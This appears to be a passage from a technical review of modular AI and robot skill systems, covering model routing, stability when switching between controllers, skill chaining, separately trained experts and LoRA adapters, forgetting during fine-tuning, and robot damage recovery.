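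OpenAI brought routing to a mass audience when it launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. A router sent each message either to a fast model or to one that reasons for longer before answering. OpenAI soon added a menu that let users override the router, and in December 2025 it removed automatic routing for people on its free and cheapest paid plans. Mills reports that by August 2026 the leading laboratories offered menus that let users choose a model or a level of intelligence.

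Some developers train a language model to route work to other models. The Japanese company Sakana AI has trained coordinators that divide a task among several larger models, and its Fugu system (2026) continues this work. A coordinator can assign planning to one model and checking to another, whereas a simple router only picks a model for each request. In both cases, the choice depends on what each model is good at and what it costs. Business Standard notes that models and prices keep changing, so a routing policy that works well today may need retesting after an update.

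### Dependence on one model

A single language model often selects all the skills in a library, so the skills are less independent than they may look. If the skills are text files, the same model also carries them out. The team that writes the files then depends on the whole model, even if it contains experts.

How well a robot carries out instructions depends partly on the language model that chooses its skills. In SayCan, Ahn and colleagues kept the robot's skills the same and replaced the language model PaLM with FLAN. Correct plans fell from 84% to 70%, and completed instructions fell from 74% to 61%. This dependence can also be an advantage, because a better language model improves the use of every skill without retraining the robot's movements.

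Li tested an extreme case of one model with many skills by replacing teams of three or four agents with a single call to GPT-4o-mini. The agents' roles, such as solving a problem and checking the solution, became sections of one prompt. Accuracy on three tests stayed within 4 percentage points of the teams' accuracy, and the amount of text processed fell by 54% on average because the agents no longer exchanged messages. One of the tests checked only whether code had valid syntax, so it could hardly have detected a loss of quality. The same model wrote and checked the solutions in both setups, so the original agents were no more independent than the prompt sections that replaced them.

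Engineers can reduce the dependence on a particular language model by giving it less to decide. RoboAware's small learned model chooses the method, and the coding agent writes only one short program at a time. Zhou and colleagues found only small differences among three coding agents on four simulated tasks. But if a team's language model both selects and follows its skill files, the team needs to retest every skill when it changes the model, even if the files stay the same.

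## What can go wrong when control passes from one skill to another?

A system can fail when one skill takes over from another, even if the arbiter chooses sensible skills and each one works when tested alone. The arbiter may switch so often that no skill makes progress, or a skill may finish in a position from which the next one can't start. Even small chances of failure add up to a large one over a long sequence. Switching can also make a system unstable even when all of its controllers are stable.

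### Switching back and forth

Suppose the delivery robot comes to a pillar and has one skill for passing it on the left and another for passing it on the right. Both skills have a value of 5.0, but sensor noise moves each estimate up or down by as much as 0.2. If the arbiter picks the skill with the higher estimate ten times a second, the robot may keep switching between left and right and drive into the pillar. Control engineers call this rapid switching chattering. Sutton and colleagues' proof that interrupting a skill does no harm doesn't rule it out, because these estimates are noisy.

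Lecture slides from TU Delft give two remedies. The first is a margin, which engineers call hysteresis. The arbiter keeps the current skill until another is better by more than a fixed amount. Noise can separate the two equal skills by at most 0.4, so with a margin of 0.5 the robot never switches because of noise alone. However, it also ignores some real differences. If passing on the right is really worth 5.1, a robot that has started left never switches. The robot is certain to switch at once only when the real advantage exceeds 0.9.

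The second remedy is to require a minimum time in each skill, called the dwell time, but this makes the system slower to react. A robot that moves at one metre per second and must keep each skill for two seconds can travel two metres before another skill takes over, even if someone steps in front of it. Engineers can exempt an emergency stop from the rule, but then they have to check what happens if the stop triggers repeatedly.

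### Two stable controllers, one unstable system

Chattering is not the only danger. Branicky (1995), in *Studies in Hybrid Systems*, gives an example in which two controllers each bring a system to rest, but switching between them drives it ever further away. The state of the system is a point (*x*, *y*), rest is the point (0, 0), and *x′* and *y′* are the rates at which *x* and *y* change:

- Controller 1: *x′* = −0.1*x* + *y*, *y′* = −10*x* − 0.1*y*
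- Controller 2: *x′* = −0.1*x* + 10*y*, *y′* = −*x* − 0.1*y*

Without the −0.1 terms, controller 1 would move the state clockwise around an ellipse on which 10*x*² + *y*² stays constant. This ellipse is about 3.16 (√10) times as tall as wide. The −0.1 terms slowly shrink it, so the state spirals in to rest. Controller 2 does the same around an ellipse about 3.16 times as wide as tall.

Suppose the state starts on the *x*-axis at a distance of 1 from rest. Controller 1 moves it from the narrow side of the tall ellipse to its far end, on the *y*-axis. This multiplies the distance by 3.16, and the shrinking reduces the result by about 5%, to 3.01. Another quarter-turn under controller 1 would bring the state back to the narrow side, at a distance of 0.91. Instead, the arbiter switches to controller 2, whose ellipse is narrow where it crosses the *y*-axis, so the state moves outward again.

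| Turn completed | Distance with controller 1 alone | Distance when switching at each axis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Quarter | 3.01 | 3.01 |
| Half | 0.91 | 9.05 |
| Three quarters | 2.72 | 27.2 |
| Full | 0.82 | 82.0 |

Each controller first moves the state away from rest and then brings it closer, but the arbiter always switches before the state starts to return. Branicky notes that the system becomes stable if the controllers swap roles. Each then runs only while it brings the state closer to rest, and the distance falls to 0.09 after half a turn. Both systems use the same controllers and switch equally often, so testing each controller on its own could not show which system is stable.

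Real systems also switch in this way. Branicky analysed an aircraft control system that switches between two controllers, one for tracking and one for regulating the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Engineers had previously checked the stability of such systems only by extensive simulation, but he proved it for a realistic set of cases.

### Guaranteeing stability

Liberzon and Morse (1999), in *Basic problems in stability and design of switched systems*, distinguish systems that are stable however they switch from systems that are stable only under certain kinds of switching. One way to achieve the second kind of stability is to set a dwell time, a minimum time each controller must run before the next switch, so that it can undo any growth in the system's state that it caused at the start.

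The wait between switches can be long. In Branicky's example, the shape of the ellipse can multiply the distance by at most √10, however long a controller runs, while the −0.1 terms multiply it by e^(−0.1*t*) after time *t*. The combined factor is below 1 once *t* exceeds ln(√10)/0.1, or about 11.5. That time is nearly six full turns and 23 times as long as the quarter-turns in the table. If each controller runs for only about 11.4 units and stops at the far end of its ellipse, the distance still grows by about 1% per switch.

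This calculation is close to a bound by Morse, which Shorten, Wirth and colleagues describe in *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems*. They note that the wait it gives is usually longer than necessary, and that nobody had found a way to calculate the shortest safe wait, even for simple classes of system. Hespanha and Morse showed that only the average time between switches has to be long enough, provided that short waits don't cluster too much, so a system can occasionally react quickly.

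Engineers can avoid waiting altogether if they find a common stability measure, a number that falls whichever controller is running. Its technical name is a common Lyapunov function. Suppose the two controllers were instead:

- *x′* = −0.1*x* + *y*, *y′* = −*x* − 0.1*y*
- *x′* = −0.1*x* + 10*y*, *y′* = −10*x* − 0.1*y*

Both skills now make the state spiral in toward the origin, one circling ten times as fast as the other. The squared distance from the origin, *x*² + *y*², falls at the same rate under each, so the arbiter can switch between them at any moment without making the system unstable.

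Branicky's original pair can't have such a measure, because some ways of switching make it unstable. Shorten and colleagues give a test for the simplest kind of measure, a quadratic one like *x*² + *y*², for two stable controllers and two variables. If the matrices *A*₁ and *A*₂ hold the controllers' coefficients, the controllers share a quadratic measure exactly when neither *A*₁*A*₂ nor *A*₁*A*₂⁻¹ has a negative real eigenvalue. Branicky's pair fails the test because *A*₁*A*₂ has eigenvalues of about −1 and −100.

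In *Stability of switched systems*, Liberzon, Hespanha and Morse proved that a common quadratic measure exists for a wider family of controllers. The easiest members to recognise are those whose order doesn't matter, so that running the first for one second and then the second for two leads to the same state as running the second for two seconds and then the first for one. The circular pair has this property. However, Shorten and colleagues warn that the family is very limited, and that a small change to a controller can take it out of the family.

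A common measure also makes the controllers less independent. A team must check each new controller against that measure, and may have to reject one that works well alone. *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Branicky, 1993) offers a looser rule that gives each controller its own measure, which must be no higher when the controller resumes than when it last stopped.

In the unstable example, controller 1's measure is 10*x*² + *y*². The measure is 9.05 when controller 1 stops on the *y*-axis and 820 when the arbiter would next switch back to controller 1, so the rule forbids the switch. If controller 2 runs for another quarter-turn, the measure falls to 7.4 and the rule allows the switch. The rule guarantees that a system that starts near rest stays near rest, but not that it comes to rest.

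All these proofs need equations for how the system moves under each controller. Engineers have these equations for many aircraft and motors, but seldom for a neural network that uses camera images to open doors. For learned skills, they usually have to rely on margins, dwell times and testing.

### Ending where the next skill can't start

*MobiAgent* (2026) describes a robot that was throwing away a soda can. Its pick-up skill grasped the can but left the arm raised and turned away from the bin. The program that monitored each skill accepted the result because it checked only whether the pick-up had worked. The problem appeared when the next skill had to start from a posture unlike those in its training.

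*AtomBridge* (2026) defines the skill-chaining gap as the mismatch between the states where one task ends and the states where demonstrations of the next task began. A skill learned from demonstrations may fail outside those demonstrated starting states, even when a person could easily make the correction.

A single network that has learned all the skills can still perform a skill worse after other skills than on its own. In *Long-VLA* (2025), a single vision-language-action model did worse on a task after other tasks than when starting from a familiar state. *UniCross* (2026) tested a single policy that grasps an object, moves it, and then turns or slides it within the hand. The third step succeeded less often in the sequence than when tested alone. The researchers counted only attempts in which the first two steps had succeeded, so earlier failures can't explain the difference.

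### Errors over a sequence

If ten skills each succeed 95% of the time, and their failures are independent, all ten succeed about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). With twenty skills, that falls to about 36%. For a ten-skill task to succeed 95% of the time, each skill has to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

Skills rarely fail independently. Suppose a task needs ten skills, each of which succeeds 95% of the time when tested separately. If a dirty camera causes every failure, the robot might fail at everything on 5% of days and complete the whole task on the others, for an overall rate of 95%. Poor handovers lower the overall rate, because a skill succeeds less often when it starts where the previous one stopped. If this cuts the success rate of every skill after the first to 85%, the chance of completing all ten falls to 22%.

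If the robot can retry each failed skill once, with the same chance of success, each skill's success rate rises from 95% to 99.75%, and the chance of completing all ten rises to about 97.5%. But the robot must detect the failure and be able to undo it. The checking program in *MobiAgent* would not have triggered a retry, because the pick-up had met its criterion for success.

### Training skills to fit together

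In 2009 George Konidaris and Andrew Barto introduced skill chaining, which trains each new skill to end where the next can begin. The method works backwards from the goal. Suppose the delivery robot's docking skill works whenever the robot is within two metres of the charger and facing it. That region becomes the target for the preceding skill, which might drive the robot there from the corridor. The system then learns where in the corridor the driving skill works, and those places become the target for a skill that gets the robot through the door. The system keeps adding skills until the chain reaches the robot's starting point.

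*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of reinforcement learning with skills, compares each skill to a funnel. The wide end is the skill's initiation set, the states in which it can start, and the narrow end is the smaller set of states in which it stops. Skill chaining places the narrow end of each funnel inside the wide end of the next. One weakness of skill chaining is that it steers every variable into a set range at once. When a robot drives to a dock, for example, its driving skill might learn to position the arm as well as the wheels, although the arm's position doesn't affect docking.

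*Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) identifies a second weakness in skill chaining, which finds suitable handover states but doesn't control how an earlier skill's actual end states are spread around them. To address this, some later methods train each new skill from the states in which the previous one stopped. Others learn a separate policy to bridge the gap between the two skills, or penalise a skill for stopping in states that the next one can't use. According to *LodeStar* (2025), such methods typically need a lot of practice, labelled demonstrations or heavy computation.

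*SkillWeave* (2026) uses a correction that requires no further training. As one skill finishes, it generates candidate movements, and the system favours those that bring the arm and hand closer to the starting positions in the next skill's demonstrations. The correction stops after a set number of steps in case the robot can't reach such a position. The comparison uses the robot's posture, so it doesn't directly correct the position of an object that the first skill misplaced.

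Fitting skills to one another makes them harder to rearrange. If engineers replace the docking skill with one that needs the robot within one metre, the driving skill may stop too far away and need retraining. A library of ten skills that can follow one another in any order has 90 possible handovers, while a single chain through all ten has nine. Training each skill from more varied starting positions, as *MobiAgent* suggests, could help with many handovers at once, but it gives every skill more to learn.

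In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured how a badly designed handover hurts performance on simulated robot arms. Their system gave control to four modules in turn, each for a fixed number of steps, whatever the state of the task. Of the attempts in which the robot got the objects into the required arrangement, only 2.3% ended with the objects still in place. This percentage rose in every training run when the researchers replaced the fixed step counts with a condition that detects when a module should stop.

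A single policy with the same training budget kept the arrangement in 73.4% of such attempts. The comparison removed the switching, so it doesn't show how much a better handover would help. It also isn't a fair test of specialised skills, because Qin and colleagues found that all four modules had learned the whole task despite their labels. Changing modules therefore added no ability and could only disturb what the previous module had achieved.

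In one study, the highest success rate of a single method ranged from 23.3% to 73.3% depending on the random numbers used in training. A robotics team that compares one run before a correction with one run after it could easily mistake this random variation for an improvement.

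## Can a language model gain a new skill without retraining the whole?

A written skill file can direct the abilities a language model already has, but it can't add new ones. If a model writes poor code, detailed instructions about coding will help only a little, so its developers have to do more training. They can put most of the new learning into an extra expert or adapter and leave the rest of the model nearly unchanged. In a test published in April 2026, a model built this way scored almost as well as a fully retrained one. But careful training of a single network can also add a skill with little loss of what the network learned before.

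### Joining experts after training

Developers who train experts apart usually join them in four steps:

1. They copy a base model once for each domain, such as maths or law.
2. They train each copy on its own domain. The copies exchange no information, so teams can work on different machines and schedules.
3. They place the copies' feed-forward blocks side by side in each layer, where the blocks become experts. The experts share all the other weights, including the attention layers that let each token draw on earlier ones, so the developers average the copies' versions of these.
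4. They train a router to weight the experts for each token.

Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Branch-Train-Merge*, trained a separate language model for each kind of text, such as scientific or legal writing, then combined the models. This predicted text better than a single model trained with the same amount of compute. It worked poorly when they split the text at random, so the gain came from giving each model its own subject. *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* (2024) explains that developers at first combined the complete models only when running them. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, put the separately trained models, or experts, into one network using the steps above, then trained that network further so that it learned which experts should process each token.

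Morrison and colleagues' system, BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), extends this approach to the later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model that could already chat and follow instructions. The maths and code experts went through mid-training on a large body of text from their domain, fine-tuning on example answers, and then reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check. The tool-use and safety experts were only fine-tuned. Each expert trained beside a frozen copy of the base model's feed-forward blocks, and that copy later became the fifth expert.

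An earlier system, FlexOlmo, kept all the shared layers frozen, but Morrison and colleagues found that this failed in the later stages. The tool-use expert, for example, has to learn new tokens that mark the start of a function call. It scored 20.3 out of 100 with the shared layers frozen and 46.4 when the researchers also trained the layers that read and write tokens. Reinforcement learning on maths made no progress until they unfroze the attention layers too. The new abilities therefore depend partly on changes to the shared layers.

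Forgetting also happened within individual experts. When the maths expert was fine-tuned only on maths examples, it scored 15.7 on chat, compared with 48.9 for the base model. Mixing in general examples raised its chat score to 40.9 and also improved its maths score. Developers also mix in general examples when they retrain a single network, so training experts separately doesn't remove the need for general data.

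The final router training needed only 5% of the fine-tuning data, drawn from all the domains.

### How BAR compares with retraining

Morrison and colleagues compared BAR with several other ways of adding the same four domains. The overall score is the average of the five categories in the table and two others, knowledge and reasoning, whose scores varied much less.

| Model | Overall | Chat | Maths | Code | Tool use | Safety |
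|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.3 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| Continued training, one domain after another | 45.3 | 38.8 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 93.1 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 46.7 | 36.4 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 |
| Retraining without mid-training | 47.8 | 43.9 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |
| Full retraining | 50.5 | 43.2 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 |

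BAR's lead over the model that scored 47.8 is weak evidence for separate training, because BAR's maths and code experts had mid-training and that model did not. Full retraining included mid-training and beat BAR by 1.4 points. Nearly all of that gap comes from code, where full retraining led by 59.6 to 49.9. The code expert scored 50.4 before the researchers merged it with the others, so the shortfall arose in its training, not in the merging. But full retraining requires an early version of the base model and all the mid-training data, which most outside developers don't have.

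One expert can be replaced with little effect on the model's other skills. When the researchers replaced the code expert with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning, the combined model's code score rose by 16.5 points, from 33.4 to 49.9. Its maths, tool use and safety scores each changed by less than half a point. Adding reinforcement learning to the maths expert raised the maths score by 13.0 points, and no other score changed by more than 1.1.

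As Morrison and colleagues say, BAR can update experts without degrading existing domains, at least in these replacements. However, the base model's chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7 when the researchers added the four experts. The score fell by almost exactly as much with continued training of a single network, and by less with both kinds of retraining. Keeping the original feed-forward blocks didn't protect chat performance, probably because the shared layers had changed and the new experts contributed to every answer.

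BAR also has an advantage in size. It has five sets of feed-forward blocks, which hold most of a model's weights, while the retrained models have one. To tell whether its results come from size or from separate training, researchers would need to train a network with five experts jointly on the same data. Branch-Train-MiX doesn't provide this comparison because its five experts were also trained separately.

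BAR scores highest with soft selection and all five experts running on every token. The researchers also trained and tested the router with fewer experts active.

| Active experts | Overall | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 |
| 4 | 48.2 | 55.1 | 48.5 |
| 3 | 36.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 |
| 2 | 38.8 | 23.4 | 19.3 |
| 1 | 31.1 | 12.2 | 10.3 |

With two experts active, the maths score drops to 23.4, about the same as the base model's. Before the merge, the maths expert and the frozen original scored 55.8 as a pair. The right two experts are therefore enough for maths, which suggests that the router often fails to select them. BAR is good evidence that experts can be trained separately, but it offers only weak support for switching among a few of them at each token. Wang and colleagues had the opposite result with EMO. Its experts train together, but the model keeps nearly all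 its accuracy on a task with an eighth of them.

### What each new domain costs

If a model is retrained on every domain each time one is added, the total amount of training grows with the square of the number of domains, as it did with the robot's skills. If one domain takes one unit of training, adding ten domains one at a time takes 55 units, 10 of them for the tenth domain alone. Training ten separate experts takes 10 units in all.

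Retraining only after every five new domains would reduce the 55 units to 15 (5 + 10). Each expert also takes more than one unit to train, because it trains beside a second, frozen expert. Morrison and colleagues call the increase moderate. If it were 50%, ten experts would also take 15 units. The modular design would still let developers release each domain as soon as it was ready.

The router needs retraining each time a domain is added, on examples from all the domains. If that takes 5% of a unit per domain, ten additions take another 0.05 × 55 = 2.75 units. The router's total training still grows with the square of the number of domains, but it stays small until there are many of them.

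This calculation leaves out the work of retraining every expert when developers replace the base model, since the old experts can't benefit from a better one. It also leaves out the extra computation for each answer, which increases with each added domain because the combined model grows and BAR works well only with most of its experts active. For a model with many users, this extra computation could soon exceed the amount saved in training.

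Routers can also forget. *LEGO*, which adds experts to existing mixture-of-experts models, warns that simply continuing to train on a new domain can overwrite what the router has learned. It therefore pushes tokens from the new domain towards the new experts and limits changes to the old ones. *Nexus* (2025) instead gives the router a numerical summary of each expert's training data, so it has some information about a new expert from the start. With little fine-tuning data, this improved results on a new domain by 18.8% relative to the baseline.

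### Libraries of low-rank adapters

A whole expert is often more than a new skill needs. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, adds a much smaller set of weights. *Orion* (2026) gives the calculation for one layer:

Y = XW + α(XA)B

- X is the layer's input and Y is its output.
- W is the original weight matrix, with *d* rows and *d* columns. It stays fixed.
- A has *d* rows and *r* columns, and B has *r* rows and *d* columns. Only these two matrices learn.
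- α sets the strength of the adapter.

The number *r*, called the rank, is far smaller than *d*. If *d* is 4,096 and *r* is 16, W has about 16.8 million weights, while A and B together have 131,072, or 0.8% as many. The adapter can make only fairly simple changes to the layer, but a developer can store hundreds of adapters in the space of one model.

A program can install an adapter by adding the product AB to W, then subtract AB before installing the next one. It can also calculate the outputs of W and AB separately, which makes switching quick but can slow the model's answers by up to 30%, according to *Sparse High Rank Adapters* (2024). Either way, removing the adapter restores the original model.

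Adapters can also replace whole experts. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) describes FlexMoRE, a Danish project that turned most of the experts in a FlexOlmo-style model into adapters. The best version beat a model with full-size experts while using less than a third of the parameters. Reasoning tasks such as multi-step maths needed higher-rank, and so larger, adapters than recalling facts did, so the saving in parameters depends on the skill.

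The system still needs a way to choose an adapter. *LoRA-Switch* (2024) uses a router that typically picks two adapters for each token. IBM's Granite Switch changes adapters less often, between the steps of a job. IBM Research's *Building AI more like software* describes libraries of adapters that each do one narrow task, such as rewriting a search query or checking an answer for invented facts. A developer's program calls an adapter like an ordinary function, inserting a special token into the text. An extra layer in the model then activates the adapter that matches the token.

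Switching adapters normally slows a language model down. The model saves intermediate results for the text it has already processed, but a new adapter changes the weights that produced them, so the model has to process all the text again. IBM uses a variant called activated LoRA, which affects only the text after the switch. The saved results stay valid, so a job with several steps runs much faster.

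In IBM's own test, a model with 3 billion parameters had to decide whether an answer met a set of requirements. Its balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on answers that pass and answers that fail, was 51% with a prompt and 84% with the adapter. Guessing would score 50%, so the prompted model did hardly better than chance. The adapter clearly improved the model's performance, but IBM did not compare it with retraining the same model.

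Ge (2026), an independent researcher, tested switching more directly in *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)*. He invented two languages, a data format and a programming language, by shuffling the symbols and keywords of JSON and Python. He trained an adapter for each on a model with 35 billion parameters. The model then had to translate a data file and write a program to process it, using ordinary or invented languages. The table shows how many of 50 tasks it passed in each combination.

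| Method | Both ordinary | Invented format | Invented programming language | Both invented | Total of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 42 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 64 |
| One adapter trained on both languages | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Router chooses at each token | 41 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 43 |
| Separate agents with their own adapters | 38 | 2 | 19 | 0 | 59 |
| Fixed rule based on the file type | 45 | 18 | 30 | 8 | 101 |
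| Model chooses its own adapter | 45 | 37 | 30 | 4 | 116 |

Switching adapters in the middle of a task worked best, whether the model or a fixed rule chose the adapter. Choosing again at every token was worse than using no adapter. But when the task needed both invented languages, the model that chose its own adapters passed only 4 of 50 tasks. Multiplying its pass rates on the two languages separately (37/50 × 30/50) gives about 22 expected passes, or 28 failures. It failed 46, so combining the skills seems to account for about 18 of the failures.

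The joint adapter scored zero on the longer tasks because it had lost other abilities, including ordinary Python. It still did better than the specialised adapters on both invented languages when Ge tested them outside those tasks. Its training data contained only the invented languages, with nothing to help it keep its earlier abilities. The experiment also used only two adapters and one training run, so it doesn't show how well a model would choose from a large library of adapters.

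### How much does a single network forget?

The case for separate components is strongest if adding a skill to one network badly damages its other skills. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) looked for such damage in nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair consisting of a model before and after further training. They counted the questions that the model answered correctly before the training but incorrectly afterwards. An average score can hide these losses, since a model that forgets ten answers and learns ten others scores the same as before.

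They also subtracted the losses expected from luck alone. On a test with four options, a model that scores 80% has answered about 6.7% of the questions correctly by guessing. If it scores 80% again after training, and its guesses are independent, it should get a fifth of those wrong, so about 1.3% of the questions would look forgotten although the model had lost nothing.

Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and larger models tended to forget less. It was consistently high in models trained on a narrow set of coding problems. Some of that forgetting was a change in how the models answered, with models putting their answers inside code or ignoring the required format. Harmon and colleagues also tried averaging a trained model's weights with those of its original version, but this did not reliably help.

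Developers can reduce forgetting by replaying old data, and a language model can produce that data itself. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, had a frozen copy of the original model generate text. They then trained the model on the new task with a penalty for changing its predictions on that text. The total error is L(new task) + λ × L(replay), where a larger λ protects the old abilities more. They tested this by training a model with about a billion parameters to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its scores on science and general knowledge, and the penalty prevented almost all of this decline.

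Replay stops working when a model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a tiny model on 17,000 tokens per parameter, several hundred times the ratio that makes the best use of a training budget. It could then learn more Spanish only by getting worse at English. Developers train some small models this heavily because small models are cheap to run. A new expert adds weights, so it could help most in these models, whereas a larger network with spare capacity may need only replay. The tests covered models of up to about a billion parameters, so the effect in much larger ones is uncertain.

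How much a model forgets when it learns a new skill also depends on the training method. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning on example answers with reinforcement learning, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning improved performance on the new task but worsened it on others, while reinforcement learning brought similar or larger gains with no noticeable loss elsewhere. They attributed the difference to the training data, since in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own current answers. Fine-tuning also caused considerably less forgetting when the model generated new answers to train on at the start of each pass through the data. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that models forget more when training moves their answers further from the original ones, and that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions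 that stay close to the original model.

One explanation for BAR's success, from Morrison and colleagues, is that late reinforcement learning on maths and code damages earlier safety training in a single network. Chen and colleagues saw no such damage on two safety tests, which casts some doubt on this explanation, though they trained on one task at a time. The effect is also small in BAR's own comparison, where the safety score was 94.0 with BAR, and 92.8 and 90.4 with the two kinds of retraining.

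Low-rank adapters (LoRA) don't reliably prevent forgetting if they stay switched on. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small older model, on several tasks in a row. Forgetting was 19.9% when all the weights could change and 0.6% with LoRA, but LoRA also learned less and ended with lower average accuracy, 59.5% compared with 64.5%. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) found more forgetting with LoRA. After training on medical guidelines, a model scored 1.9 points lower on unrelated tests when all its weights could change and 6.0 points lower with LoRA. Marek and colleagues also found that LoRA learned less and forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning.

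Replay also helps adapters. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that replay cut forgetting more than sevenfold with LoRA, without reducing what the model learned. A library of adapters protects against forgetting mainly because the adapters can be switched off. While an adapter is active, the model can forget like any other model, as Ge's joint adapter did.

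### Training specialists, then merging them into one network

Several developers now train specialist models separately, then teach a single model to imitate them all instead of switching among them at run time. According to Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, MiMo Flash v2, DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra were all trained this way, with a specialist for each of several domains and more than ten specialists in the two later systems. The single model writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards those of the specialist for that subject.

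Interconnects gives two main reasons for training separate specialists and then using them to train one final network. Reinforcement learning on maths, code and agent tasks in the same run eventually improves one at the expense of another, and separate specialists let more teams work at once. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 were trained by other methods. DeepSeek V4 selects experts at every token, but those experts are parts of the final network and don't correspond to the specialists used to train it. To add a domain later, the developers could reuse their old specialists, but they would have to train the final network again.

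## Does switching adapt faster than relearning when conditions change?

Developers can choose when to add a skill to a language model, but a robot may have to adapt in the middle of a job, for instance after a leg breaks. Whether switching skills gets it working again sooner than retraining depends mostly on which skills are already in its library.

### Three cases

Suppose the delivery robot's building changes in one of these ways:

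- The cleaners polish the floor, so the robot's wheels slip. The robot already has a skill for driving slowly, so a stored skill fits.
- The owner puts a hinged door in front of the charging station. The robot can open hinged doors and can dock, but has never done one straight after the other. Stored skills fit if the robot combines them.
- The owner installs a sliding door, and nothing in the library fits.

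| Case | Switching | Retraining one network |
|---|---|---|
| A stored skill fits | The robot only has to find the skill | Needs new examples and training, unless the network already copes |
| Stored skills fit in combination | The arbiter needs a new order or new weights, and the handovers may fail | Needs examples of the combination, perhaps only a few |
| Nothing fits | Fails until someone adds a skill | Needs examples of the new task, and may damage old abilities |

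Switching should therefore have the largest advantage in the first case and little or none in the last. The robot usually can't tell at the start which case it is in, and trying old skills on a sliding door takes time it could have spent learning.

Even when a stored skill fits, finding it can be slow. If one skill out of *n* works and the robot tries them in random order, it needs (*n* + 1)/2 trials on average. That is 5.5 trials for a library of ten skills and about 6,500 for a library of 13,000.

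### Finding a gait for a damaged robot

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014, published in Nature in 2015), Cully, Clune and colleagues gave a six-legged robot a library of about 13,000 ways of walking. After being damaged, the robot typically needed eight trials to find one that worked.

Each gait is a list of 36 numbers that control how the joints swing. The researchers described each gait by the share of time that each of the six legs touches the ground. With five levels per leg, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible descriptions. A program simulated millions of gaits on an undamaged robot and kept the fastest it found for each description. The program needs to run only once for each robot design.

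When the robot notices that it has slowed down, it searches the library:

1. It picks a gait that it expects to be fast or is very uncertain about.
2. It walks that way for a few seconds and measures its speed.
3. It corrects its prediction for that gait and, to a lesser extent, for similar gaits.
4. It repeats these steps until a gait it has tested reaches more than 90% of the best speed it predicts for any gait.

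The third step shortens the search. If a gait fails because it relies on a missing leg, the robot also lowers its performance estimates for other gaits that use that leg, so one trial can rule out a large part of the library without the robot having to identify the damage.

The table shows median walking speeds in metres per second. The standard gait is a common one that engineers designed by hand.

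| Condition | Standard gait | Gait from the library |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

When the robot was damaged, the median search took 66 seconds, and most searches took between 24 and 134. After a makeshift repair to a broken leg, the robot needed only 29 seconds because the library still held gaits for six working legs. The method also worked on a robot arm with 14 kinds of joint damage and took less than two minutes.

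The same kind of search over all 36 numbers, without the library, found no working gait, so the library was essential to this method. However, the library contained the results of millions of simulated trials, while the search without it started from scratch. Cully and colleagues did not test a network trained in the same simulator and then trained further on the damaged robot, so the experiment doesn't show how much faster switching is than retraining.

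Preparing a library of skills takes time too. If it took 100 hours and saved 5 hours of retraining after each breakdown, it would save time overall only after 20 breakdowns. But engineers can prepare the library before the robot is needed, and a robot stranded in a collapsed building can't wait five hours to retrain.

The stopping rule also has a weakness when no gait works well. As gaits fail, the robot's predictions fall, and so does the speed it will accept. If the best remaining prediction were 0.05 metres per second, the robot would stop searching and use a gait that reached only 0.046 metres per second.

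*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes a later method, reset-free trial and error, which also prepares a library of behaviours in simulation. It then learns a model of how the damaged robot moves and uses it to plan ahead, accounting for uncertainty in the model's predictions. The robot can therefore string several stored behaviours together, and nobody has to carry it back to its starting point between trials.

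### Balancing several needs

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared a modular agent with a monolithic one in a simulated grid. Each agent needs four resources, such as food and water, which are concentrated in different places. Its level of each resource falls slightly at every step, and it tries to keep all four levels at 5. It can see only nearby cells and its own levels.

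The monolithic agent was one network that learned from a single reward for all four needs. The modular agent had four smaller networks, each with a reward for one need, and an arbiter that added up their values for each action. Each agent had about 1.09 million parameters in total, and both received the same inputs. Both also used the discount factor that worked best for the monolithic agent.

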